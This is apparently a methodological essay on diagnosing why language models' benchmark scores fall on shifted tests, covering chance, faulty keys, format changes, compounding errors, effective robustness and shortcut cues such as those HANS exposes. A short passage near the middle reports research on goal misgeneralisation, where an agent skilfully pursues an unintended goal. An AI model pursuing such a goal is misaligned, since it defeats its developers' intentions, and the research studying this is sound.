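Suppose a model scores 90% on one test and 80% on a second test whose inputs differ in some chosen way. The ten-point accuracy drop is a generalisation failure only to the extent that it occurs because what the model learned does not carry over to the new inputs. In their survey *Robustness in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Mishra (2025) attribute drops on out-of-distribution tests to models' tendency to exploit spurious correlations or biases in their training data. But chance, harder questions, a faulty answer key or an unfamiliar format can also lower the second score, and some questions may require information that the training data did not contain. Contamination may also have raised the first score.

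### Chance

For two tests of n unrelated questions each, with scores p₁ and p₂, the standard error of the difference is:

√{[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n}

If a model scores 90% on one 100-question test and 80% on another, the 10-point drop has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.2 to 19.8 points. With 1,000 questions per test, the interval narrows to between 6.9 and 13.1 points.

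If every question in the second test is a rewrite of one in the first, comparing the answers pair by pair is better. Suppose that, out of 100 pairs, the model gets ten questions wrong only after the rewrite and none wrong only before it. The score drops ten points, with a margin of error of 5.9 points, compared with 9.8 for unrelated questions. If the model instead gets 18 wrong only after the rewrite and 8 wrong only before it, the drop is still ten points, but the margin is 9.8, the same as for unrelated questions. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends paired comparison for two models that answer the same questions, and the same reasoning applies to one model that answers two versions.

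Rewrites of the same question are not independent questions. If a test has ten rewrites of each of 100 questions, and the model always gets all ten right or all ten wrong, the true margin of error is √10 (about 3.2) times the margin calculated as if there were 1,000 independent questions. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for such calculations, notes that standard errors can more than triple when they account for repeated sampling of the same question. Because chatbots normally pick their words partly at random, two runs of one model can also differ by more than the reported gap between two models. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a study by Messing found that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

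An item-level model deals with these problems together. It estimates a difficulty for each question and a skill level for each language model from all the individual answers. The margin of error for the difference between the two tests then accounts for both the choice of questions and the randomness in the answers.

### Faulty keys, new formats and inflated first scores

An answer key with errors marks some correct answers wrong. If a model answers 91% of the questions correctly on each of two tests, and the key is wrong for 1% of the first test and 12% of the second, the model will score about 90% on the first and 80% on the second.

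Faulty answer keys are especially common in tests made by keeping the questions that models get wrong. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) used 50,000 images that other researchers had relabelled from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The original label was wrong for 11.1% of the images. Among the images that all 66 of the study's classifiers trained with ImageNet labels got wrong, 61% were mislabelled. Selecting these images kept about a fifth of the mislabelled images and fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled ones. Guo also cites evidence that selecting language test examples by model failure tends to keep those on which annotators agree less.

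A test can contain many faulty labels that have little effect on a model's score. In ImageNet-Hard, a test built from images that one model had failed on, 32% of the images taken from ImageNet had no correct label among the accepted answers. When Guo scored models against corrected labels, the best model's accuracy changed by only 1.0 point, which is within the margin of error. Presumably the model had also misidentified most of the mislabelled images.

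To find faulty answer keys, people who have not seen the model's answers should answer a random sample of questions from both tests. The sample has to include questions the model was marked right on, because checking only its errors can raise its score but never lower it.

A change of format can be separated from a change of content by testing all four combinations, as in this invented example:

| | Old format | New format |
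|---|---|---|
| Old questions | 90% | 82% |
| New questions | 88% | 80% |

Here the format accounts for eight of the ten points and the new questions for two. Kumar and Mishra report that language models' answers can change drastically after a paraphrase or a reordering of multiple-choice options. Someone should also read a sample of the rejected answers, since the scoring program may have marked some correct ones wrong because of their layout. If the answers did get worse, this may be a generalisation failure too, because the intended rule should work in any layout. But it would not show that the model lacks the skill the questions were meant to test.

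If contamination inflated the 90%, the model may never have been that good on new questions like those in the first test. The light contamination described earlier raised scores by 10 to 11 points, enough to account for the whole drop. A third test, with new questions written the same way as those in the first, would help check this. If the model also scores 80% on that test, the shift did not cause the drop.

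### Harder questions and compounding error

A model can use the same method on both tests and still do worse on the one with longer problems. Suppose a problem takes k steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, errors are independent, and one error spoils the answer. Then:

accuracy = p · p · … · p = pᵏ

| Steps | Accuracy at 98% per step |
|---|---|
| 3 | 94% |
| 5 | 90% |
| 10 | 82% |

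Accuracy on short problems therefore predicts accuracy on long ones. Doubling the number of steps squares the accuracy, so a model that scores 90% on five-step problems should score 81% on ten-step problems. A score of 80% would be close to this prediction, but a score of 50% would imply a reliability of only 93% per step, which suggests that the steps themselves became harder or that the model's method works less well on long problems. Some versions of GSM-Symbolic, a set of rewritten school maths problems, add steps, so the extra steps may explain part of a drop in accuracy on them.

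The formula is only a baseline. Accuracy will fall more slowly than it predicts if a model checks its work and corrects some of its errors. Errors may also be concentrated in certain kinds of problem. If ten kinds are equally common, and a model always solves nine of them and always fails on the other, its accuracy stays at 90% at every length.

Questions can also get harder without getting longer. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, describe a simple item-level model for this:

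probability of a right answer = Φ(s − τ)

Here s is the model's skill, τ is the difficulty of the item, and Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which converts any number into a probability and gives 50% at zero. If difficulties in a test follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the expected score is:

accuracy = Φ[(s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)]

Suppose a test's average difficulty rises just enough to take a model from 90% to 80%, while the spread of difficulties stays the same. The same change would take a stronger model from 98% to 95% and a weaker one from 60% to 43%. If only the average difficulty changes, every model therefore moves down along the same curve. Recht and colleagues stress that this is an illustration, not the true explanation of their results, but it gives a prediction to compare with a real drop.

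### Human scores as a control

Human scores on both tests give a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on any model. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) reports them for SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. The score, F1, measures the word overlap between an answer and a reference answer. On new questions about New York Times articles, human scores fell by 0.1 points and the models' by 3.8 on average, so almost none of the models' drop can come from questions that are harder for people. On Reddit posts and Amazon reviews, human scores fell by 2.9 and 3.0 points, so about three points of a model's drop there could come from harder questions or less clear reference answers.

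This control also catches many faulty answer keys, because a wrong key lowers human scores too. Its weakness is that people and models find different things difficult. Most people would do much worse on ten-digit multiplication than on two-digit multiplication, but a similar drop in a calculator's score would still be a failure.

### The rebuilt image tests

Recht and colleagues made new test sets for the image datasets ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The new ImageNet test set had 10,000 images, which gives a 95% margin of error of at most one point, so chance cannot explain the drop on ImageNet.

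Overuse of the old tests could also explain the lower scores on the new ones. For a decade, researchers had kept whichever models and settings scored best on the old tests, which may have inflated those scores. But the better models lost less accuracy on new images. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test came with 1.1 extra points on the new one for ImageNet, and 1.7 for CIFAR-10. If the inflation had grown with selection, later models should have lost more, because they had gone through more of it. These results do not rule out an inflation that was the same for every model.

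Recht and colleagues attribute the drops mainly to slightly harder images. For ImageNet, they had asked at least ten online workers per image whether it showed the class in question. The share who agreed is the image's selection frequency. They then built three tests from the same pool of correctly labelled candidates:

| ImageNet test | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
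| Original | 0.71 | |
| Closest match to the original | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Images at 0.7 or above | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Most often selected images | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

Small differences in how people chose the images thus changed accuracy by about 14 points. But the closest match in the table was harder than the original, even though its slightly higher selection frequency means it should not have been.

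In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues trace this to noise in the ratings. Suppose someone tosses many fair coins ten times each and keeps those that land heads every time. Their record matches that of trick coins that always land heads, but they will land heads only about half the time on later tosses. In the same way, an image from a pool of mostly unclear pictures may get a high rating by luck. When Engstrom and colleagues had 40 new workers rate each image, selection frequency averaged 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the closest match. After correcting for the bias, they could not explain 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the original drop of 11.7 ± 1.0 points.

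Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, propose a different cause. Many photographs show several objects, but the original scoring accepts only one label. By their count, 48% of the new images have more than one valid label, compared with 16% of the old ones. When they accepted any valid label, the drops for 315 models shrank from 6–14 points to 0–11 points. But the extra labels for the two tests came from different projects. An earlier study that sampled 1,000 images from each test put the shares at 34.4% for the new test and 30.0% for the old. If the new test was relabelled more generously, that would have raised the new scores and made the gap look too small.

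Harder images and a failure to generalise can both explain a drop in score. Recht and colleagues blame the models' "inability to generalize" to harder images. In their small experiment with CIFAR-10, people did about as well on the new images that were hardest for models as on the corresponding old ones. If the images are harder only for models, calling them harder restates the drop without explaining it. The lower selection frequencies suggest that people also find the new ImageNet images less clear, so difficulty is a better explanation for ImageNet.

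### Effective robustness

One way to judge a drop is to compare it with the drops of other models. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, fit a curve β that predicts accuracy on the shifted test from accuracy on the familiar test, using 78 standard models. The effective robustness of a model f is its distance from that curve:

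ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Recht and colleagues' results for CIFAR-10 follow the line acc₂ = 1.69 · acc₁ − 72.7, where acc₁ is the percentage accuracy on the familiar test and acc₂ is the percentage accuracy on the shifted one. A model with 90% on the familiar test should therefore get 79.4% on the shifted one. If it gets 80%, it is 0.6 points above the line, which is its effective robustness, and its ten-point drop is typical for a model that accurate.

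A model with an effective robustness of zero can still have a generalisation failure, because all the models used to fit the curve may rely on the same shortcut, and the curve would then include its effect. A model can also have high effective robustness and still be less accurate on shifted data than a standard model. Taori and colleagues tested models trained to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to images. On one test made from video frames, these models averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness, yet the ones based on a standard network were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than the same network without that training. They had lost so much accuracy on ordinary frames that the curve predicted even lower accuracy on the shifted frames than they achieved.

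The measure also depends on one test being familiar to every model. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs, using the rebuilt ImageNet test as the shifted test. The YFCC models looked more robust when ImageNet was the familiar test, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when the familiar test used images from YFCC. A model scores lower on a familiar test that doesn't match its training data, so the curve predicts a lower score for it on the shifted test.

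Shi and colleagues therefore predict the shifted score from both familiar scores, x and y:

logit β(x, y) = w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b

The logit of an accuracy a is ln[a / (1 − a)], and the constants w₁, w₂ and b come from fitting the formula to many models. On a remade version of CIFAR-10, the ImageNet models had 3.9 points of effective robustness when measured against one familiar test but 0.6 when measured against two, so most of the apparent advantage came from the choice of test.

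This is difficult to apply to language models because developers train them on different data and often keep that data secret, so nobody knows which tests are equally familiar to them. Comparing one model with itself at different points in training avoids part of the problem. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two families of language models, OPT and OLMo2, on small samples of SNLI or MultiNLI and tested them repeatedly on seven other data sets. They then removed the part of each score that accuracy on the familiar data predicted. The remainders on two of these tests could be positively or negatively correlated, with no consistent pattern across models. An unusually large drop on one test is therefore weak evidence about how a model will do on another.

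### Splitting a drop into three parts

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, divide the rise in error between training distribution P and test distribution Q into three parts. They introduce a shared distribution S, which contains only inputs that occur in both, weighted towards those that are common in both:

s(x) ∝ p(x) · q(x) / [p(x) + q(x)]

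Let R_P(x) be the model's error rate on input x when the answers follow the training distribution, and R_Q(x) its error rate when they follow the test distribution. E_S, for example, is an average over inputs from S. Then:

error on Q − error on P = {E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]} + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + {E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q]}

The first term covers familiar inputs that are harder than the average training input. The second covers changes in the right answer to the same input. The third covers inputs that are rare or absent in training.

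Suppose a model judges whether one sentence implies another. All its training data comes from ordinary prose, but half of the test comes from contracts. The test's annotators also label some long sentence pairs by a different convention from the one used in the training data.

| Kind of pair | Share in training | Share in test | Share in S | Error, training answers | Error, test answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
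| Short, ordinary prose | 75% | 25% | 60% | 5% | 5% |
| Long, ordinary prose | 25% | 25% | 40% | 25% | 30% |
| Contracts | 0% | 50% | 0% | | 22.5% |

1. On the training distribution, the error rate is 0.75 · 5 + 0.25 · 25 = 10%.
2. On the shared inputs with training answers, it is 0.6 · 5 + 0.4 · 25 = 13%. Harder familiar inputs add three points.
3. On the same inputs with test answers, it is 0.6 · 5 + 0.4 · 30 = 15%. The new convention adds two.
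4. On the test, it is 0.25 · 5 + 0.25 · 30 + 0.5 · 22.5 = 20%. Unfamiliar inputs add five.

So at most half of this drop from 90% to 80% is a failure to generalise to unfamiliar inputs, and part of that half may be because some contracts are hard for anybody. The method measures the effect of unfamiliar inputs but doesn't show why the model does badly on them.

With real data, researchers estimate S by training a second classifier to tell which distribution an input came from. They give the most weight to inputs that the classifier can't confidently assign to either distribution. Cai and colleagues applied this method to a model that used census data to predict whether a person had a job. The model was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where its training data came from, and 61% accurate in Maryland. The three terms were 0.8, 6.3 and 1.4 percentage points. The second was largest because the researchers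 had deliberately left out education, which affects employment and differs between the two states.

The decomposition is not valid if the two sets of inputs have nothing in common, which is nearly the case for whole sentences from different sources. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024), which describes a later method of this type, suggests first converting text into embeddings or interpretable concepts. The result then depends on that conversion. In Cai and colleagues' test on satellite images, almost all of a standard network's drop fell under the two input terms. For another network, trained to produce similar internal features for old and new images, most of the drop fell under changed answers. That training had hidden the differences between the images, so the same features corresponded to different correct answers in the old and new sets.

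### Questions the training data could not answer

Some questions cannot be answered by any rule learned from the training data. If a tax law changed after the developers collected the data, a model cannot infer from it which form the new law requires. A wrong answer is then due to missing information, since nothing in training favoured the right answer over the alternatives.

A simple check is to put the missing information, but not the answer, in the prompt. If the model chooses the right form after reading the new law, its ability to apply laws generalised and it lacked only the facts. If it still answers according to the old law, missing information was not the only problem. When the model may lack a skill rather than a fact, researchers can train a similar model on some examples of the new task. If that model succeeds, the task is learnable, and the original training data probably lacked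 something the first model needed.

### Diffuse errors and scores below chance

The pattern of errors can distinguish a model that makes mistakes on all kinds of question from one that follows a wrong rule. Two models might both score 80% on a shifted test. One scores 80% on every kind of question, which fits harder questions or a less reliable method. The other scores 98% on the four fifths of questions where some cue agrees with the right answer and 8% on the fifth where the cue points to a wrong answer, which fits the use of that cue as a shortcut.

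Guessing gives 50% on average when a question has two equally common answers. A model that scores 8% on 100 such questions is wrong too consistently to be guessing, and reversing its answers would give 92%. It must be detecting something that separates the two answers and using it the wrong way round, like the cue-only model that scored 10% when its cue reversed. A score below chance is therefore stronger evidence that a model is consistently applying a wrong rule than a score at chance, which could also mean that the model had no useful method.

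Researchers also need to rule out three other explanations: the answer key may follow a different convention, the scoring program may have swapped the answer labels, or the answers may not be equally common. If 46% of the right answers are "yes", a model that always says "yes" scores 46% without having learned a meaningful rule. Boglioni and colleagues report that four OPT models trained on MultiNLI averaged 46.3% to 48.6% on PAWS, a test of sentences with similar wording. A slight imbalance in the answers, combined with a preference for one of them, could explain such small deviations from 50%.

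When answers are free text, guessing scores almost 0%, and no score can fall noticeably below that. Researchers can instead work out which wrong answer a suspected rule would produce and count how often the model gives it. For the missing carry described earlier, they would count the two-digit sums that come out exactly ten too low.

Research on agents makes a similar distinction between capability failures, in which an agent performs badly, and goal misgeneralisation, in which it competently pursues the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but ran past it to the end. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, diagnose goal misgeneralisation only when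 the system can achieve the intended goal in the new setting but its behaviour fits some other goal.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a practical reason for the distinction. An agent that plans for the wrong goal may do more harm if its developers improve its understanding of the world. But *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) points out that the two kinds of failure are often hard to tell apart in practice.

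### Whether the cause matters

For a model's users, a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80% means twice as many wrong answers. If the model misreads a patient's records, the patient is no better off because the records were unusually hard. Taori and colleagues describe one model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. They call the first more robust, but a user who expects only shifted inputs should choose the second, because it gets more of them right.

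This argument applies only to real losses. A user loses nothing if the drop comes from a faulty answer key or from chance, or if contamination inflated the first score, because then the model was never 90% accurate. The remedy also depends on the cause. In one of Cai and colleagues' cases, the training data contained too many young people, and giving more weight to the older people raised accuracy on the general population from 69% to 80%. In another, the data contained only young people, so reweighting was impossible and the researchers had to collect new data.

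A claim about what a model learned always depends on why its score fell. If a model scores lower on longer sums but is just as reliable at each step, the lower score does not show that it failed to learn addition. Anyone making such a claim therefore has to rule out other explanations. A user, however, can reasonably stop trusting the model on the new inputs before the cause is known.

### An order for the checks

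The cheapest checks come first, along with those that could make the later ones pointless:

1. Calculate the margin of error, using pairs where possible and treating rewrites of one question as a group. If the range includes zero, collect more questions.
2. Have people answer a random sample from both tests without seeing the key or the model's answers. Correct the keys and compare the human drop with the model's.
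3. Test old and new questions in both formats, and read some of the answers that the scoring program rejected.
4. Write fresh questions of the first kind. Use the score on these as the starting point if it is lower than the original one.
5. Predict the drop from the number of steps and from the scores of other models with similar training data. Only a larger drop needs a special explanation for this model, although a shared shortcut can hide in the prediction.
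6. Supply any facts or conventions that the training data may have lacked, and test again.
7. Name a wrong rule that could produce the remaining errors. Then write new questions on which that rule and the intended one give different answers, and check which answers the model gives.

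## Tests that remove or reverse a surface cue

Researchers can test for a suspected shortcut by removing its cue from the questions or by making the cue point to a wrong answer. They can also keep the cue and remove the information the intended rule needs, so that any success has to come from the cue. The best-known early examples come from natural language inference research in 2018 and 2019. Researchers still use these test designs, although the models of that time are obsolete.

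### History: guessing the label from one sentence

Whether one sentence implies another depends on both, so a classifier that is given only the second sentence, the hypothesis, should do no better than always choosing the most common label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained such a classifier, called a hypothesis-only baseline, on single words and pairs of neighbouring words. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test pairs correctly, against 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI it scored 53.9% for genres in the training data and 52.3% for other genres, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

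The cues came from the way online workers wrote the sentences. To contradict a caption quickly, workers negated something or wrote that somebody was sleeping, which rules out most activities. For entailment they replaced specific words with general ones, and for neutral sentences they often added a purpose, which made those sentences longer. SNLI's instructions may have encouraged this, because their example for two dogs in a field gave "There are animals outdoors" as the entailed sentence, and "animal" and "outdoors" both became strong cues for entailment.

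A high hypothesis-only score shows that a data set contains cues, but not that a model given both sentences uses them. Gururangan and colleagues divided the test pairs into "easy" ones, which a hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three models given both sentences scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on the cues. But the hard set also includes pairs with debatable labels or difficult inferences, so the cues may not explain the whole gap. The model probably also needed the premise for many of the hard pairs it got right.

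Deleting the easy pairs from the data doesn't solve the problem, because removing every contradiction that contains "no" leaves the word only in entailments and neutral pairs, where it becomes a cue for those labels. Using language models instead of people to write the sentences doesn't solve it either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also do well on model-written sentences. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences did much better on other models' sentences than on SNLI, so the models may write in similar ways.

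A recent version of this test removes the question from a multiple-choice exam. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) gave GPT-5.6 only the four answer options for each of 400 legal questions. The model chose the right option about half the time, regardless of its position in the list, compared with 25% for guessing. Some of this accuracy may come from legal knowledge, if only one option states the law correctly. But when a model can answer without the question, a right answer to the full item is weak evidence that it applied the law to the facts described.

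### History: HANS and word overlap

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built HANS, a test in which word overlap no longer signals entailment. They suspected that models predict entailment whenever the hypothesis uses only words from the premise, is an unbroken run of words from it, or is a complete clause or phrase within it. For each of these three rules, they wrote five sentence templates on which the rule gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 premise-hypothesis pairs from each template, for a total of 30,000.

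| A premise supposedly entails | Premise and hypothesis for which this is wrong | BERT where the rule is right | BERT where the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any sentence made from its words | The doctors visited the lawyer. / The lawyer visited the doctors. | 95% | 16% |
| Any unbroken run of its words | The senator near the lawyer danced. / The lawyer danced. | 99% | 4% |
| Any complete clause or phrase in it | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. / The actor slept. | 98% | 16% |

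HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so guessing gives 50%. BERT, trained on MultiNLI, scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test. On the HANS examples where the rules fail, it scored only 4% to 16%, far below chance, and its errors were the ones a model following those rules would make. Three older models did about as badly or worse.

Faulty labels or confusing sentences cannot explain this pattern. Three linguists unfamiliar with the test agreed with its labels 97% of the time. Online workers averaged 76%, but they did about equally well on entailments (75%) and non-entailments (77%), so they were not following the overlap rules. The researchers also chose nouns and verbs that fit together in any order, so a model could not answer based on how plausible a hypothesis sounded.

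Training on MultiNLI favours these rules. Among the training pairs whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise, 2,158 are entailments and 261 are not, so the first rule is right 89% of the time. In about half of the exceptions, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, which a model can learn as a separate cue. But pairs with complete overlap make up only 0.6% of the training set. A strict overlap rule therefore cannot explain much of BERT's 84%, although a looser tendency to treat more overlap as a sign of entailment could explain more.

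To test whether the models could do better, McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data. BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to about 100%. Because HANS was now in distribution, they also withheld some templates from the added data and tested on those, with mixed results. When the added passive sentences were all non-entailments, BERT got every withheld passive entailment wrong, and the same happened with the labels swapped. It had apparently replaced the overlap rule with a rule about passives. On a separate test of comparisons between things such as cats and dogs, the extra training raised accuracy on short non-entailments from 28% to 73%, but on long ones only from 26% to 33%.

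### History: the same training, different rules

Results from a single trained model may reflect bad luck in training. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times. The runs started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting parameters of the final layer, which picks the label. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary MultiNLI pairs, and any two gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs on average.

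On HANS pairs where the overlap rule fails, the BERT models' accuracy ranged from 5% to 55% across training runs. On sentences that just swap subject and object, as in the example of the doctors and the lawyer, it ranged from 0% to 66%. Someone who trained BERT only once might have concluded that it ignores word order or that it often uses it, depending on the run.

The wide range of scores on the swapped sentences points to underspecification, but the results on passives do not. No run scored above 4% on passives where the first sentence does not entail the second, such as "The senators were helped by the managers" and "The senators helped the managers". For passives, either the data or the pretrained model probably favours the wrong rule.

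*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes Juneja and colleagues' later analysis of the same 100 models. The runs that handled word order and the runs that relied on overlap lay in separate regions of low training error, which suggests that they had learned different solutions.

### Sentence patterns tied to subject areas

HANS concerns a classifier trained for one task. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar shortcut in language models that follow instructions. They suspected that the cue was the sentence pattern, the sequence of word classes such as adverb, verb and noun. If most training questions about one subject share a pattern, a model may learn to treat that pattern as a sign of the subject.

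They took facts from Wikipedia in 17 categories, such as the country a place is in, a person's occupation or a book's genre. Each category got its own sentence pattern, worded vaguely so that the words would not reveal the category. One pattern for countries, for instance, used the phrase "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with". The resulting 21,606 training examples covered 10,225 subjects. They fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open language models, on these examples at sizes of 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters.

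The test used five kinds of wording. Four keep the sentence pattern, and two of those four destroy the meaning. The researchers tried each wording within the right domain and across domains, where a fact about a country, for example, appears in the pattern for genres. The table shows simplified examples, with the accuracy of the instruction-tuned models within the domain first and across domains second:

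| Wording | Example | 1B | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Where is Paris located? | 93% / 42% | 92% / 51% | 94% / 40% |
| Synonyms | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | 91% / 40% | 91% / 43% | 93% / 42% |
| Antonyms | Where is Paris undefined? | 90% / 41% | 90% / 49% | 93% / 56% |
| Disfluent | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | 24% / 25% | 22% / 27% | 13% / 24% |
| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | 53% / 44% | 75% / 63% | 84% / 50% |

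The disfluent example has the same word classes in the same order as "Where is Paris located?", but it is not a meaningful question. If a model still answers "France", it cannot have reached that answer by understanding the prompt. It may have treated the pattern of word classes as a request for a country, or it may have memorised that Paris and France go together, in which case it would answer "France" to almost any prompt containing "Paris".

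If the models were only recalling memorised pairs, changing the pattern should not matter, and accuracy should be high for every wording both within and across domains. Instead, accuracy fell by 37 to 54 percentage points across domains for the exact, synonym and antonym wordings, so memorisation cannot fully explain the results. The models usually failed on disfluent prompts, scoring between 13% and 27%, so the answer "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" is not typical. The antonym scores are better evidence, because reversing a prompt's meaning within its domain hardly changed accuracy.

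The drop across domains may also be due to the vague wording, which often left the sentence pattern as the only sign of which fact the prompt asked for. A model that gives a genre when a place name appears in the genre pattern is applying what it learned in training, and the prompt does not make clear that a country is wanted. The experiment therefore shows that language models can learn to use sentence patterns in this way, but not how often ordinary training data leads them to do so.

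Shaib and colleagues also tested models without further training, using prompts from FlanV2, a public collection of instruction data. For this test, they counted a pattern as within the domain if the model had answered correctly with its exact wording, and as outside it otherwise. When classifying the sentiment of tweets, with synonyms in the prompt, OLMo-2 7B scored 85% within the domain and 48% across domains, and GPT-4o scored 69% and 36%. That definition itself creates some gap between the scores, because a model that has failed with one wording will often fail with a close variant too.

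They call the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick speculative, because nobody outside the companies can confirm that these models were trained on FlanV2. They suspect that Llama 4 Maverick memorised pairs, since its scores on an inference task hardly changed across domains. They did not test reasoning models.

### Finding cues automatically

In all these studies, somebody first had to guess the cue. UNMASK, the system by Ravuru and Srivastava described earlier, automates this step:

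1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text.
2. A statistical test checks which patterns predict a label, and a second sample has to confirm the result.
3. A language model edits each pattern out of some examples while trying to keep the right answer the same, and a different model checks the edits.
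4. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls reliably after the edits, the pattern counts as a cue that the classifier uses.

On MultiNLI, UNMASK found ten cues, including several forms of word overlap, negation in the hypothesis and hypothesis length. The edits confirmed that BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. Neither model relied on the pairing of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although this cue multiplied the odds of a contradiction by ten.

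Ravuru and Srivastava also ran a control on film reviews, where words of praise and complaint predict the label because they express it. The statistical test picked out ten such patterns in each of two data sets. Thirteen of the twenty occurred often enough for the editing test, which confirmed none of them. BERT's predictions stayed about the same when an edit removed a patterned word but kept the sentiment. This is how a model should treat "amazing", whose status Gardner and colleagues and Eisenstein dispute.

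Retraining with the confirmed cues balanced across labels raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 65.0% and lowered its accuracy on MultiNLI by at most 1.2 points. RoBERTa started at 74.5% on HANS and gained 4.1 points. A classifier that always answered "entailment" would score 50% on the whole of HANS, just below BERT's original score. After retraining, BERT still relied on overlap in many cases.

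The method can find only cues that a simple program can detect, which excludes tone and topic. An edit may also change more than the intended pattern, and when several cues occur together the editor removes them all, so the measured effect of any one cue may be too large. In a human check of 100 accepted edits, 94 left the correct answer unchanged.

### Option order, wording and layout in recent models

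A chatbot has no fixed training task like MultiNLI, but it can still respond to the form of a question. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) describes an example in which Phi-3-mini, a small model from 2024, had to say which type of energy a radiator gives off. With "heat" as option A, the model answered A, and a test that used only this order would have counted the answer as knowledge. When the researchers moved "heat" to B, C and D in turn, the model still answered A, which now stood for "electrical", "solar" and "light".

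Models change some answers when the options are reordered, but they also change some when asked the same question twice. To separate the two effects, Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, gave 60 reasoning questions to 41 versions of commercial and open models in the original form, with new option labels, with a new option order, and again in the original form. They then subtracted the share of answers that changed on the exact repeat from the share that changed with new labels or a new order.

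In one group of 18 model versions, reordering changed answers 8 percentage points more often than repetition did. The difference was 17 points in a second group of ten and 0.6 points, within the margin of error, in a third group of 13. The third group ran without a temperature setting, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. Developers of reasoning models often do not let users set it, so reasoning models may be common in that group. But the groups differ in both models and settings, so the comparison does not show why reordering had so little extra effect in the third.

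A model's score can stay the same even when many of its answers change. GPT-4o got 39 of 50 questions right both before and after Satla and Nagaraj replaced the option labels, but eleven of its answers changed: five from right to wrong, five from wrong to right, and one from one wrong answer to another. Four answers changed when the test was repeated without modification. GPT-4o answered only 31 questions correctly in all three versions (original, relabelled and reordered).

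For changes in wording, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the right answers. They tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, the leading commercial models of 2025, as well as several open models. The table gives the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, for the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over the six benchmarks:

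| Change to the prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, odd spacing, split or missing words | 6.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Extra spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Added personas, emotional phrases or explanations | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

The two commercial models were much less sensitive to layout than the small open model, but damaged words still lowered their scores by several points. These are worst-case scores, and the lowest of several noisy scores will usually be below the original even if the changes don't affect the model. GPT-5 might also have done better with its full reasoning. Among six open models, a single change to the prompts altered the ranking in 63% of cases.

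Romanou and colleagues also report how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the form of the prompt. Let Y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The total variance is the sum of two parts:

Var(Y) = variance between questions + average variance between versions of the same question

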